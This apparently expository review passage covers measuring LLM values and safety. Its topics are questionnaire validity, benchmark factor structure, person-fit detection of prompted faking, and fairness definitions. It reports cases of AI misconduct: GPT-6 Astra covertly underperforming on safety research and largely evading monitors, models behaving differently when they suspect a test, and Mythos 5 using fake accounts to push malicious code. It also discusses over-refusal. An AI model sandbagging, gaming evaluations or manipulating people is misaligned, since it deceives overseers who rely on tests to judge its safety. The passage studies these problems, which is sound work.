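To check reliability, they changed the tests in three ways and counted how many answers stayed the same. These are the averages for the 17 models:

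| Change | Sexism | Racism | Morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items reworded | 57% | 62% | 63% |
| Answer options in reverse order | 65% | 62% | 58% |
| Prompt ends in a question mark, not a colon | 92% | 89% | 88% |

Rewording the statements changed about four in ten of the models' answers. People also change some answers when a statement is reworded, and Jung and colleagues judged the models' changes acceptable after comparing them with 144 people. They were more worried about the order of the options, which has little effect on people. When the order was reversed, Qwen 2.5 14B kept 91% of its answers on sexism, while the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19%. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on racism when the order was reversed but all of them when only the punctuation changed, so it was probably choosing options by their position.

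The scores correlated with one another much as they do in people. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of 0.47). Higher scores for endorsing authority went with higher scores for "benevolent" sexism, the view that women are pure and need men's protection (0.43). Higher scores for endorsing fairness went with lower scores for "hostile" sexism, the view that women try to control men (−0.37). These correlations are convergent evidence, but they all come from a single method, which Campbell and Fiske had warned against relying on.

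The behavioural tasks were a harder test and covered sexism, racism and morality. For sexism, each model wrote reference letters for 24 men, all called Joseph, and 24 women, all called Kelly, with matching ages and occupations. A program counted words tied to male stereotypes, such as leadership, and female stereotypes, such as warmth, and compared the odds of finding them in letters for each sex. For racism, users who differed only in race asked where to live in a large American city, and the model chose from 20 neighbourhoods. The score measured how much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users were than those recommended to other users. For morality, the models gave advice on dilemmas such as whether to report a colleague's poor work, and GPT-4o judged whether the advice upheld the value in question. GPT-4o's labels matched human labels for 88 of 100 answers.

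None of the three tests predicted behaviour in the 16 models that could do the tasks. For the moral values, the correlations between scores and behaviour were negative or weakly positive. For sexism and racism, they were negative, so models with lower prejudice scores tended to behave in a more prejudiced way. A company that chose a model for its low racism score would have been more likely to get one that sent white users to richer areas.

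Model size may explain part of this reversal. Within a family, larger models tended to score as less racist on the racism test but to discriminate more in the housing task. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the housing score rose from 0.86 at 7 billion parameters to 3.21 at 72 billion. Larger models may be better at recognising racist statements and at identifying which neighbourhoods are well off. Gemma 3 1B had the best housing score, 0.01, but it may have lacked the information about neighbourhoods needed to discriminate.

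Random variation in the behaviour scores doesn't explain the result. Based on the published spread across five runs, the average scores have a reliability of about 0.83 for the letters and 0.99 for housing. It is less clear whether the letter score measures sexism. The program counts any word that begins with an entry on its lists, and one entry for assertive, "agentic" language is "do", so it would count "doubt" as agentic. Jung and colleagues also used only one task for each construct.

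### A questionnaire written for language models

Jung and colleagues' results don't explain why the questionnaires failed. Perhaps LLMs can't describe themselves accurately, or perhaps they can but human constructs are the wrong ones to ask about. Contreras tried to separate these explanations by writing a questionnaire about things LLMs do.

Contreras started with 12 tendencies from research on LLMs, such as flattering users, refusing harmless requests and adding unrequested detail. Each tendency had 20 statements to rate and five scenarios with four possible responses, for a total of 300 items. The statements describe behaviour ("I tend to") instead of feelings, avoid words like "always", and don't ask for comparisons with other models. About half of them are reverse-keyed.

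The answers of 25 models from 17 developers produced five factors, based on 100 of the 240 statements:

- *Responsiveness*: adapting to the user and engaging with the request.
- *Deference*: staying within the request and withholding judgement.
- *Guardedness*: being cautious and refusing ambiguous requests.
- *Boldness*: being original, confident and opinionated.
- *Verbosity*: adding disclaimers, introductions and offers of more help.

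The questionnaire was very reliable by the usual internal checks. Alpha was at least 0.93 for every factor, and the models' scores in the first 15 runs correlated at 0.965 or more with their scores in the last 15. The factor loadings in the two halves were nearly identical, with Tucker's φ at 0.957 or higher. When the same models took a human Big Five questionnaire, the extraversion scale had an alpha of only 0.17 because they tended to agree with ordinary and reverse-keyed items alike.

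The factor structure is less secure. A standard rule suggested 19 factors, but Contreras chose five after comparing solutions with five to nine factors. The comparative fit index was 0.65, well below the usual cutoff of 0.90. Few reverse-keyed items remained in the boldness and verbosity scales, so the response bias that Meyer and colleagues found could have inflated alpha for both scales.

To measure behaviour, Contreras wrote 20 casual requests, four for each factor. One asked for restaurant recommendations, which left room for strong opinions. Each model answered each request five times, producing 2,500 responses. A group of 151 people rated 300 of these responses on all five factors, with a median of 37 ratings per model. Three LLMs, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, also judged the full set, except for responses from their own developers' models.

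| Factor | Self-report and people | Self-report and LLM judges | People and LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.18. For example, Llama 4 Maverick rated itself slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it 1.92 standard deviations more guarded. Claude Opus 4.6 rated itself 1.98 standard deviations less guarded than average, while people rated it slightly more guarded than average. People and LLM judges agreed far better with each other, so the models did differ in ways that outsiders could see.

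Human constructs can't be the whole explanation for the gap, then, since a questionnaire about LLM behaviour has it too.

### Correcting for unreliable ratings

A low correlation could also mean that the human ratings were too noisy to predict. Spearman's correction for such noise divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the questionnaire's reliability and the ratings' reliability. Contreras estimated the reliability of the ratings by splitting each model's ratings into two random halves, correlating the halves across the 25 models, and using the Spearman-Brown formula to adjust for the halved number of ratings. After 1,000 such splits, the estimate for verbosity was 0.31. The verbosity questionnaire's reliability from run to run was above 0.99, so it barely affects the correction.

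If self-reported verbosity tracked the behaviour perfectly, the true correlation would be 1 and the observed one would be about √0.31, or 0.56. The observed correlation of 0.40 is about 71% of that maximum (0.40/0.56), so the estimated true correlation is 0.71.

| Factor | Reliability of human ratings | Ceiling | Observed | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
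| Deference | 0.31 | 0.55 | −0.10 | −0.18 |
| Guardedness | 0.62 | 0.78 | −0.14 | −0.18 |
| Boldness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Verbosity | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.71 |

The correction makes a large difference for verbosity, but the other four self-ratings still don't predict behaviour. The failure is clearest for guardedness. Its ratings were the most reliable, so a strong relationship would have been visible, but the observed correlation was slightly negative.

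However, the 0.71 estimate is very uncertain. The 95% interval for the observed correlation ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Dividing both ends by 0.56 gives −0.32 to 1.25, a range that includes zero as well as impossible correlations above 1. Verbosity was also the factor most dependent on a single developer, since its loadings changed considerably when Contreras left out OpenAI's four models.

Counting words gives a check that doesn't depend on raters. Models that rated themselves as verbose did not write noticeably longer responses (a correlation of 0.12), although people's verbosity ratings did correlate with length (0.44). The self-reports were somewhat better at predicting how often a model offered further help (0.35). If self-reported verbosity tracks anything, it is probably unrequested additions like these rather than length.

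### Why agreement with LLM judges can mislead

Models' self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but at only 0.18 with people's. Developers who checked a helpfulness questionnaire only against LLM judges would have concluded that it worked. Contreras warns that the usual safeguards wouldn't reveal the problem. Checking that several judges agree can't expose a bias they all share, and controlling for length, formatting and exclamation marks didn't weaken the correlation between self-report and the judges' ratings.

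One possible explanation is that training gives LLMs a shared idea of a good assistant, which affects how they describe themselves and rate others. Another is ordinary noise, which can be tested by assuming that a single trait lies behind all three measures, with loadings *a* for self-report, *b* for the judges' ratings and *c* for people's ratings. Self-report and people's ratings should then correlate at *ac*. The other two correlations are *ab* and *bc*, and their product, *ab²c*, can't be larger than *ac* if the loadings are between 0 and 1. Self-report and people's ratings should therefore correlate at 0.53 × 0.59, or about 0.31, at the least, but the observed correlation was 0.18.

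This suggests that self-report and the judges' ratings share something that people's ratings lack, but with 25 models the difference between 0.53 and 0.18 could still be chance. It was only just significant (p = 0.04), without adjusting for the five factors tested. The judges also rated all 2,500 responses and people only 300, so the human averages were noisier, though correcting for that noise raises 0.18 only to 0.26. On the other four factors, self-report didn't predict the judges' ratings well either. The evidence for a shared bias therefore comes from one factor, but it is the one closest to general helpfulness, which developers are especially likely to measure this way.

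### Leaning towards approved answers

People often answer questionnaires in ways that make them look good, which psychologists call *social desirability bias*. Salecha and colleagues found the same bias in LLMs in 2024. According to Contreras's summary of their results, answers to Big Five items moved towards the approved end of each trait as the number of items grew, by up to 1.2 standard deviations. The shift was larger in more capable models. Salecha and colleagues linked it to signs that the model was being evaluated, which also affect tests of behaviour.

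Contreras and Jung et al. both asked each question separately, so the models never saw several items together. But a single item can still make the approved answer obvious. Jung et al. suspect that asking directly whether women are too easily offended triggers safety training that a request for a reference letter does not.

*Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared models' answers with known human answers to 406 questions from large public surveys and a study of risky choices. The models mostly answered in the role of human respondents with given backgrounds. On questions where people tend to present themselves favourably, all 23 models in the main results leaned further towards the approved answer than people did. The lean was small, averaging 0.57 on an index where 0.5 means no difference from people.

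The bias seems to come mainly from the later stages of training. At four of five sizes, instruction-tuned Qwen 2.5 models were more biased than the untuned versions. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In the three models that Li and colleagues tested with different instructions, the bias was largest when the model answered as itself, as it does in self-report questionnaires. It was smaller when the model played a person, and smallest when it predicted a person's answer.

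If every model's self-ratings shifted equally towards approved answers, their correlation with behaviour wouldn't fall, because the models' ranking would stay the same. Unequal shifts and a narrow range of scores do lower it. If one model leans further towards approved answers than another, part of the gap between their fairness scores will reflect that lean rather than fairness. In Contreras's study, every model rated itself between 1 and 2 on deference, which left little room for differences to show.

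Li and colleagues also propose a correction. They ask each question twice, once with a described person and once with a neutral instruction to be a survey respondent, and adjust the probability of each answer *a*:

corrected P(a) ∝ P(a | person) / P(a | neutral)^α

Suppose a model must choose between an approved and a disapproved answer. It gives the approved answer 80% of the time when it plays a certain person and 90% of the time under the neutral instruction. With α = 0.5, the approved answer gets a weight of 0.8/√0.9 = 0.84 and the disapproved answer gets 0.2/√0.1 = 0.63. Rescaling these weights to add up to 1 gives the approved answer a probability of 57%. In tests on Qwen3-32B, an α of about 0.5 brought the model's answers close to the human results on all six kinds of question, while an α of 1 overshot on several.

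This works for simulated people because the description of the person still affects the answers after the model's default is removed. When a model answers as itself, that default is what the test is trying to measure. Using the same prompt for both questions with α = 1 would make every answer equally likely. Li and colleagues could also check their results against real survey answers, but no true answer is known for how much a model values fairness.

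### The case for self-report

The best evidence for self-report comes from *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, which Serapio-García and colleagues published in a journal in 2025. According to Contreras, they collected more than half a million answers from 18 LLMs. In the largest instruction-tuned models, personality scores correlated at about 0.80 to 0.90 with established measures of the same traits. When they used prompts to raise or lower a trait, the text the models then wrote changed in the expected direction, so questionnaire scores can predict behaviour.

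However, the prompts changed the scores and the text together. If a prompt describes a very outgoing character, the model will agree that it likes parties and will also write chatty posts, so the score predicts the posts because the same prompt caused both. Jung and colleagues and Contreras compared models without assigning them characters, so both sets of results can be true. A clinic that tells its assistant to be gentle might use a questionnaire to check quickly whether the instruction had an effect, but it shouldn't use one to choose between two developers' models. Jung and colleagues add that Serapio-García and colleagues found good reliability and validity in only 8 of the 18 models, and that the results could depend on which characters that study used.

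Prompts may also affect a model's values less than its personality. When Li and colleagues told three models to play selfish people who tolerated harm, the models never scored below the human average on helping others, avoiding harm or social desirability.

A second defence is that researchers have compared questionnaires with the wrong behaviour. *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing* (2025) draws on the "correspondence principle" from social psychology, which holds that a measure predicts an outcome best when the two are equally specific. In one study of people, attitudes to Afrocentric hair predicted reactions to a case of hair discrimination at work better than general attitudes to Black people did. By this standard, a broad sexism inventory is a poor match for word counts in reference letters. A fairer test would ask a model whether it describes men and women differently when recommending them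 for jobs.

This is a good objection to Jung and colleagues' comparison but a weaker one to Contreras's. Contreras's questionnaire items were about specific behaviours in conversation, and the raters judged the same five properties, seeing between 7 and 19 different responses from each model. But many of these responses answered requests aimed at a different factor, so the match wasn't exact. When Contreras used only the four requests written for each factor, the average correlation was 0.01, but those scores came from too few ratings to be reliable.

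Defenders can also point to the small samples. Contreras calculates that confirming a true correlation of 0.40 would take about 50 models, twice as many as the study had, and models from the same developer aren't fully independent. The results make a moderate correlation unlikely on average across the five factors, but they don't rule one out for any single factor, and for responsiveness the interval reached 0.46.

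The problem may also lie in the rating scale rather than in self-description generally. In Contreras's scenarios, each model chose the response it would be most likely to give, which is closer to real use. But the scenario scores were unrelated to the ratings for the same tendencies, with an average correlation of −0.07. At least one of the two formats must therefore measure the models' behaviour poorly, and Contreras compared only the ratings with behaviour, not the scenario scores.

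## Measuring safety-related behaviour when models may notice the test

If questionnaires don't predict how models behave, researchers can test the behaviour directly. But a test of values, unlike a mathematics exam, requires test-takers to behave as they usually do. An exam measures *maximum performance*, the best someone can do. People can't solve equations that are beyond them, so they can fake the result only by doing worse on purpose. A test of patience or honesty measures *typical performance*, what someone usually does, which people can fake in either direction. For example, a job applicant who knows that the interviewer is looking for patience can act patient for an hour.

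Values are propensities, so measuring them requires tests of typical performance. A dosage question can show that a medical assistant calculates correctly even if the assistant notices the test. But a test of whether it is candid with frightened patients works only if it acts as it would with real ones, and it may not do so if it notices the test. Most evidence on this problem comes from safety tests, which check whether models refuse harmful requests, answer harmless ones and tell the truth.

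### What eight safety benchmarks measure

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* is the largest psychometric analysis of such tests so far. The researchers, two of them at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), gave 192 models the 5,255 questions from eight benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT, Claude and Gemini models. The researchers collected one answer per question from each model at temperature zero and scored it using the benchmark's own method. They then dropped the questions that didn't distinguish between any of the models, which left 5,067.

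They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, counting the response that the benchmark rewards as correct. This gave each model eight trait levels. A factor analysis of these levels, for the 134 models with a valid score on every question, grouped the benchmarks like this:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
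| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned LLM | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| TruthfulQA | Answering truthfully | Text-similarity program | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
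| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

One factor explained 47% of the variance in the trait levels, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01), so refusal strictness is a very poor predictor of a model's truthfulness. Contextual harm was more closely related to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.65.

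The third factor is the least secure. Some statistical criteria favoured three factors and others two, and the researchers treat only "at least two" as firmly established. They also chose the factor names themselves to summarise which benchmarks grouped together. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only two benchmarks scored by matching set phrases, so by Campbell and Fiske's reasoning, the "contextual harm" factor may partly reflect this shared scoring method. Oddly, Do-Not-Answer, a refusal benchmark, grouped with TruthfulQA.

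The researchers then built a 25-question test for each factor, together using under 2% of the questions. Among models left out of the calibration, the short tests ranked models much as the full benchmarks did, with correlations of 0.94 for refusal strictness, 0.83 for truthfulness and 0.89 for contextual harm. Random sets of 25 questions reached 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87, so careful selection mattered for truthfulness but hardly at all for contextual harm. Adaptive tests needed only about ten questions to rank models well on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard. But with 50 questions, a random sample estimated the full score at least as well as an adaptive test on five of the eight benchmarks.

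Tests this short make it practical to check a model repeatedly during training, but they are no more valid than the benchmarks they came from. Reproducing a HarmBench score with ten questions is no evidence that the score predicts what a model does in use.

### Why one average safety score misleads

Suppose a developer averages scores on five benchmarks of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. A useless program that refuses everything scores 100% on the first five and 0% on the last, for an average of 83%. It ranks above a model that makes the right choice 80% of the time on all six. With one benchmark of each kind, the program would average 50% and rank below the model, which would still average 80%. The ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the developer includes.

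Real models show the same conflict. Scores on OR-Bench-Hard correlated at about −0.7 with scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, a stronger opposition than Desai and colleagues found between refusal and over-refusal. When the researchers averaged the three benchmarks without reversing any scores, the opposing scores partly cancelled out, and a 25-question adaptive test recovered the resulting ranking with a correlation of only 0.79. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard scores before averaging raised the correlation to 0.96.

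Reversing it gives a precise measure of how readily a model refuses, but a higher score no longer means a better model. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* therefore recommends reporting separate scores when benchmarks measure different things and justifying the weights used in any average.

### A curve with two sides

In an ordinary IRT curve, the expected score only rises as the trait increases. That works within a benchmark that rewards only refusal, but not for a request where too little or too much caution leads to a bad answer. If someone caring for a parent asks how many sleeping pills would be dangerous, a reckless assistant gives a bare number and an overcautious one refuses to discuss it. A good assistant explains the danger and asks whether everyone is safe.

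The "ideal band" of Romero-Alvarado and colleagues handles this case. If the band runs from a lower edge l to an upper edge u, a system with propensity θ succeeds with probability

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) × σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

Here σ(x) is the S-shaped curve 1 / (1 + exp(−x)), and r is half the width of the band. The slope a′ is a + exp(1/r) − 1, where a is the usual discrimination, so narrower bands have steeper sides. Dividing by σ(a′r)² sets the peak at 1.

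The peak is fixed at 1 because a narrow band leaves less margin for error on an item but doesn't make success impossible. Suppose a system that prefers red must choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, even a slight preference for red leads to the wrong choice. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the system can have a much stronger preference and still choose correctly. A system without the preference should get both right.

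The table shows the formula applied to invented requests, with a = 2. The harmful request has only a lower edge, at −1, and the harmless request has only an upper edge, at 1. The question about sleeping pills has both a lower and an upper edge.

| Caution (θ) | Harmful request | Harmless request | Sleeping pills |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 12% | 100% | 2% |
| −1 | 50% | 98% | 52% |
| 0 | 88% | 88% | 100% |
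| 1 | 98% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 100% | 12% | 2% |

Averaging the harmful and harmless columns gives 74% for a system that is somewhat reckless (−1) and also for one that is somewhat overcautious (1). A developer who saw only this average wouldn't know which way to correct the system. An ordinary IRT analysis would also mishandle the last column. If the test-takers were spread evenly around zero, the best-fitting curve would be flat, and an analyst might discard the sleeping-pill question because it didn't seem to discriminate between test-takers.

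The researchers estimate θ much as ordinary IRT does, except that the band for each item is already set. They tried this on 12 models with seven prompts, ranging from a strong push in one direction to a strong push in the other. The estimates had a correlation of 0.9 or more with the strength of the push in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Introversion was the main exception, where only four of the 12 models reached that level.

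Adding propensities to ability scales improved prediction only slightly. On questions where a model had to answer or say that the passage didn't contain the answer, the average AUROC rose by about 0.02. On six ordinary benchmarks, the gain was similar (0.019) when the predictor had not been trained on the benchmark, and almost zero (0.0015) when it had. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect propensities to matter more in long tasks and social settings, which they did not test.

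These experiments, like those using personality prompts by Serapio-García and colleagues, are better evidence about deliberately changed propensities than about a model's default behaviour. The items were also easy multiple-choice questions, each written to bring out one propensity, so a model could often have guessed their purpose. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* extends the method to more propensities, chosen with psychologists and behavioural scientists, and also uses prompts to move a model along each scale.

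### Answer patterns that don't fit

IRT can partly check whether a test-taker is behaving normally. Once researchers estimate someone's trait level, the model predicts which items they should pass, and *person-fit statistics* measure how far the actual answers depart from that prediction. In exams for people, a candidate who fails the easy questions and passes the hard ones may have copied the answers or stopped paying attention.

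Suppose a test-taker has a 90%, 80%, 20% and 10% chance of passing four items. Passing the first two and failing the others has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 52%. Failing the first two and passing the others has a probability of 0.04%. Both patterns score two out of four, so the total doesn't distinguish them. A common statistic, l_z, does:

l_z = (L − expected L) / standard deviation of L

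L is the logarithm of the pattern's probability. The expected pattern gets an l_z of 0.8 and the strange one gets −5.1.

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* tried this on models that had been told to act cautiously. A system prompt told each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible, either throughout HarmBench, only in its weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers call this sandbagging, which normally means underperforming on purpose. Here it raised the models' refusal scores, so it is more like a job applicant acting patient for an hour.

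Person-fit caught around nine in ten of the runs in which a model changed its behaviour selectively, but only about a third of those in which it was cautious throughout. A model that refuses more of everything has an unusual trait level but a normal response pattern, so person-fit often misses it. Comparing the new trait level with an earlier one caught most of these uniformly cautious runs, and the two checks together caught more than nine in ten runs of every kind.

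These figures come from about 30 runs of each kind, with a threshold that also flagged one genuine model in ten. If one model in twenty were faking and the check caught nine-tenths of those, about two-thirds of the flagged models would be genuine. The comparison with an earlier score also works only if the model was not faking then, so it cannot be used on a model that has faked every test.

The researchers tested only models prompted to change their behaviour, and they expect models trained to do so to be harder to catch. Underperformance can also arise without such a prompt. The blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra completed about 10% of the graded items in coding tasks described as safety research, and about 16% when matched tasks were described as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors did not flag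 the behaviour in most of the sessions where staff first noticed it. Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggests that the model had doubts about the tasks but didn't want to refuse openly, and says there is no evidence of a strategy. OpenAI confirmed the gap by giving the model the same kind of work under two descriptions, a method that doesn't require earlier results known to be honest.

### How often models suspect a test

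Current models can recognise that they may be in an evaluation without being told. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that in 96% of cases in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought.

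A model can consider that it might be in a test without believing it, and it can suspect a test and still act normally. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 used a stricter measure. An investigator examined the model's internal states as well as its text, and an LLM judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model treated the situation as a test and that this shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts reached that level, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

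Evaluators who read only a model's written reasoning would miss some of its suspicion that it is being tested. Anthropic reported that the earlier Mythos 5's awareness of being evaluated was "not always verbalized". The suspicion is also uneven, and with Mythos Preview it was more common in the scenarios where evaluators most need to see ordinary behaviour. Anthropic found it in about 29% of that model's transcripts, but the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that it rose sharply in scenarios about resisting shutdown or discovering unethical information.

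How much suspecting a test changes a model's behaviour is far less clear. cheema complains that Anthropic gave almost no estimate of the effect's size or even its direction. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a case in which models that often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, although one might expect models to behave better when they think someone is watching. OpenAI's experiments suggest that part of the gap depends on what a model thinks the test is for. A model that thinks a warning is part of a puzzle may try to get round it.

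### What this does to a value score

cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for behaviour that stays the same whether or not a model believes it is in a test. In psychometric terms, this is measurement invariance with one model in two situations in place of two groups of people. Without it, a score from a test doesn't have the same meaning as the same rate of good behaviour in use.

The distortion could be large. Suppose a model respects a patient's privacy in 98% of the conversations it takes for tests and 80% of the others. If it takes 30% of the test conversations for tests, it scores 85%. A successor that behaves the same way in both kinds of conversation, but takes 90% of the test conversations for tests, scores 96%. The developer would report a large improvement in privacy, although the rate for real patients would still be 80% if neither model took their conversations for tests.

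During an AISI cybersecurity test in July 2026, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better when investigators studied the incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test.

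The usual reliability checks can't show whether a model behaves differently because it has noticed the test. A model that always recognises the test will give consistent answers, and the test items will correlate well with one another. As with social desirability in questionnaires, a shift that was equal for all models wouldn't change their ranking. OpenAI found some support for this: models that did better in its test also tended to do better in real use. A test can therefore help someone choose between two models even if it gives the wrong rate of misconduct for both, but a claim that a model is safe enough to release depends on the rate itself.

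Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. Models sometimes excuse such behaviour by reasoning that the people involved are simulated, but *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for believing this. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight, because a model could behave well only because it is being tested.

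More realistic tests would help, though OpenAI warns that a setting that fooled one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Evaluators can also compare a model's behaviour on matched tasks with and without signs of a test, or check test scores against records of real use. Checking scores for values this way requires someone to judge real conversations by the same standard as the test, and a hospital, for example, may have good reasons not to share them.

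## Fairness as something to measure

To check a fairness score against real use, someone has to judge which of a system's decisions were fair. People can disagree about that even when they agree on all the facts, and no system can satisfy every proposed definition of fairness.

Whether a test is fair to its takers is separate from whether a system treats people fairly. A reading test is unfair to children from inland towns if half its passages are about sailing. Checks for differential item functioning (DIF) can find similarly unfair items in a test for LLMs. A benchmark could pass all such checks and still be useless for finding out which models favour men.

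An AI system that makes decisions about people serves the same purpose as a test. Hutchinson and Mitchell (2018), in *50 Years of Test (Un)fairness*, point out that a program turns facts about a person into a score much as an examiner turns answers into a mark. Much of the mathematics of fairness is therefore the same for both, and test designers had worked out a good deal of it by 1976.

### How test designers defined fair selection

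The US Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, and people soon asked whether the tests used by universities and employers broke the law. Over the next decade, psychologists proposed mathematical ways to judge whether a test was fair.

Suppose a college uses a single formula to predict students' grades from their test scores. Anne Cleary of the Educational Testing Service defined the test as biased with respect to a group if the predictions for its members are consistently too high or too low. If the formula predicts an average of 2.7 for students from one group with a certain score, and they go on to average 3.0, the test underrates them. Cleary compared SAT scores with college grades at three state-supported colleges and found little evidence of bias. Larger studies later found that the SAT predicted higher grades for black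 students than they went on to get.

Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that unfair discrimination in employment occurs when people with equal chances of succeeding in a job have unequal chances of being hired. He recognised that this is hard to measure because nobody can observe a person's chance of success. An employer sees only whether the people it hired did well.

Other researchers compared whole groups. They assumed that a test selects everyone who scores above a cutoff, and that each person would either succeed or fail if selected.

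| Proposal | What must be equal across groups | Modern name |
|---|---|---|
| Thorndike, 1971 | Number selected, divided by number who would succeed | None in common use |
| Cole, 1973 | Share of those who would succeed whom the test selects | Equality of opportunity |
| Linn, 1973 | Share of those selected who succeed | Predictive parity |
| Petersen and Novick, 1976 | Cole's share, plus the share of those who would fail whom the test rejects | Equalised odds |

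Not all of them were recommendations. Linn, for example, described a criterion without arguing for it.

In 1971, Darlington showed how far apart such rules could be by rewriting them as correlations. Suppose group membership correlates at 0.2 with later success, and test scores correlate at 0.5 with later success. How strongly may scores correlate with group membership before the test is unfair? Cleary's rule gives 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Thorndike's gives 0.2. A third rule, under which group membership must have no effect on scores beyond its link with success, gives 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. A fourth simply requires zero. (Hutchinson and Mitchell note that the match with the original rules depends on the variables being normally distributed.)

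The first three answers are all 0.2 if the test predicts success perfectly, and they move apart as its predictions get worse. If the test's correlation with success is only 0.25, Cleary's rule allows a correlation of 0.8 between group and score, while the third rule allows 0.05. A test that predicts success poorly can therefore give the groups very different scores and still count as fair by Cleary's rule.

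Cleary and Darlington treated fairness as a property of the test, while Thorndike, Cole and Linn treated it as a property of how an institution uses the test. On the second view, the same scores could be fair with one cutoff and unfair with another. Developers of AI systems face the same choice between these views whenever they release a model that other companies will use with their own cutoffs.

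The work stalled soon after a journal devoted an entire issue to it in March 1976. The definitions conflicted, and researchers had no agreed way to choose among them. Many test specialists concentrated instead on individual questions, where DIF was a more manageable problem. In 2001, Cole wrote that there had been "no broad technical solutions to the issues involved in fairness".

Institutions still had to select people. In 1981, the US employment service began ranking each test-taker only against members of their own ethnic group. The practice, known as race-norming, caused a bitter dispute, and Congress banned it in 1991.

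### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose a clinic has a program that flags patients who are likely to miss an appointment, and the clinic double-books their slots. Groups A and B have 100 patients each. In group A, 50 will miss their appointment, and in group B, 20 will. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' *base rates*.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will miss the appointment | 50 | 20 |
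| Will miss it, and the program flags them | 40 | 16 |
| Will attend, but the program flags them | 10 | 4 |
| All flagged patients | 50 | 20 |
| Share of missed appointments found | 80% | 80% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Three definitions of fairness are in wide use today, and they give different verdicts on this program:

- *Demographic parity* requires the program to flag the same share of each group. It flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it fails.
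- *Equal error rates* means that the program makes each kind of mistake equally often in both groups. It misses 20% of the no-shows in each. But it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 reliable patients in group A (20%) and only 4 of the 80 in group B (5%), so it fails here too.
- *Equal predictive value* requires a flag to be right equally often in both groups. It is right 80% of the time in each, so the program passes.

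A reliable patient in group A is four times as likely to be double-booked as a reliable patient in group B. The program also passes Thorndike's rule, because in each group it flags exactly as many people as will miss their appointments, and it passes Cole's and Linn's rules.

Better programming can't remove the conflict while some flags are still wrong. If p is a group's base rate, s is the share of true cases that the program finds, and v is the share of flags that are right, then

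false-positive rate = s × (1 − v)/v × p/(1 − p)

The false-positive rate is 0.8 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.20 for group A and 0.8 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.05 for group B. Since s and v are the same for both groups, the difference comes from the base rates. The false-positive rates can then match only if the base rates match, the program never flags anyone wrongly, or it finds no true cases.

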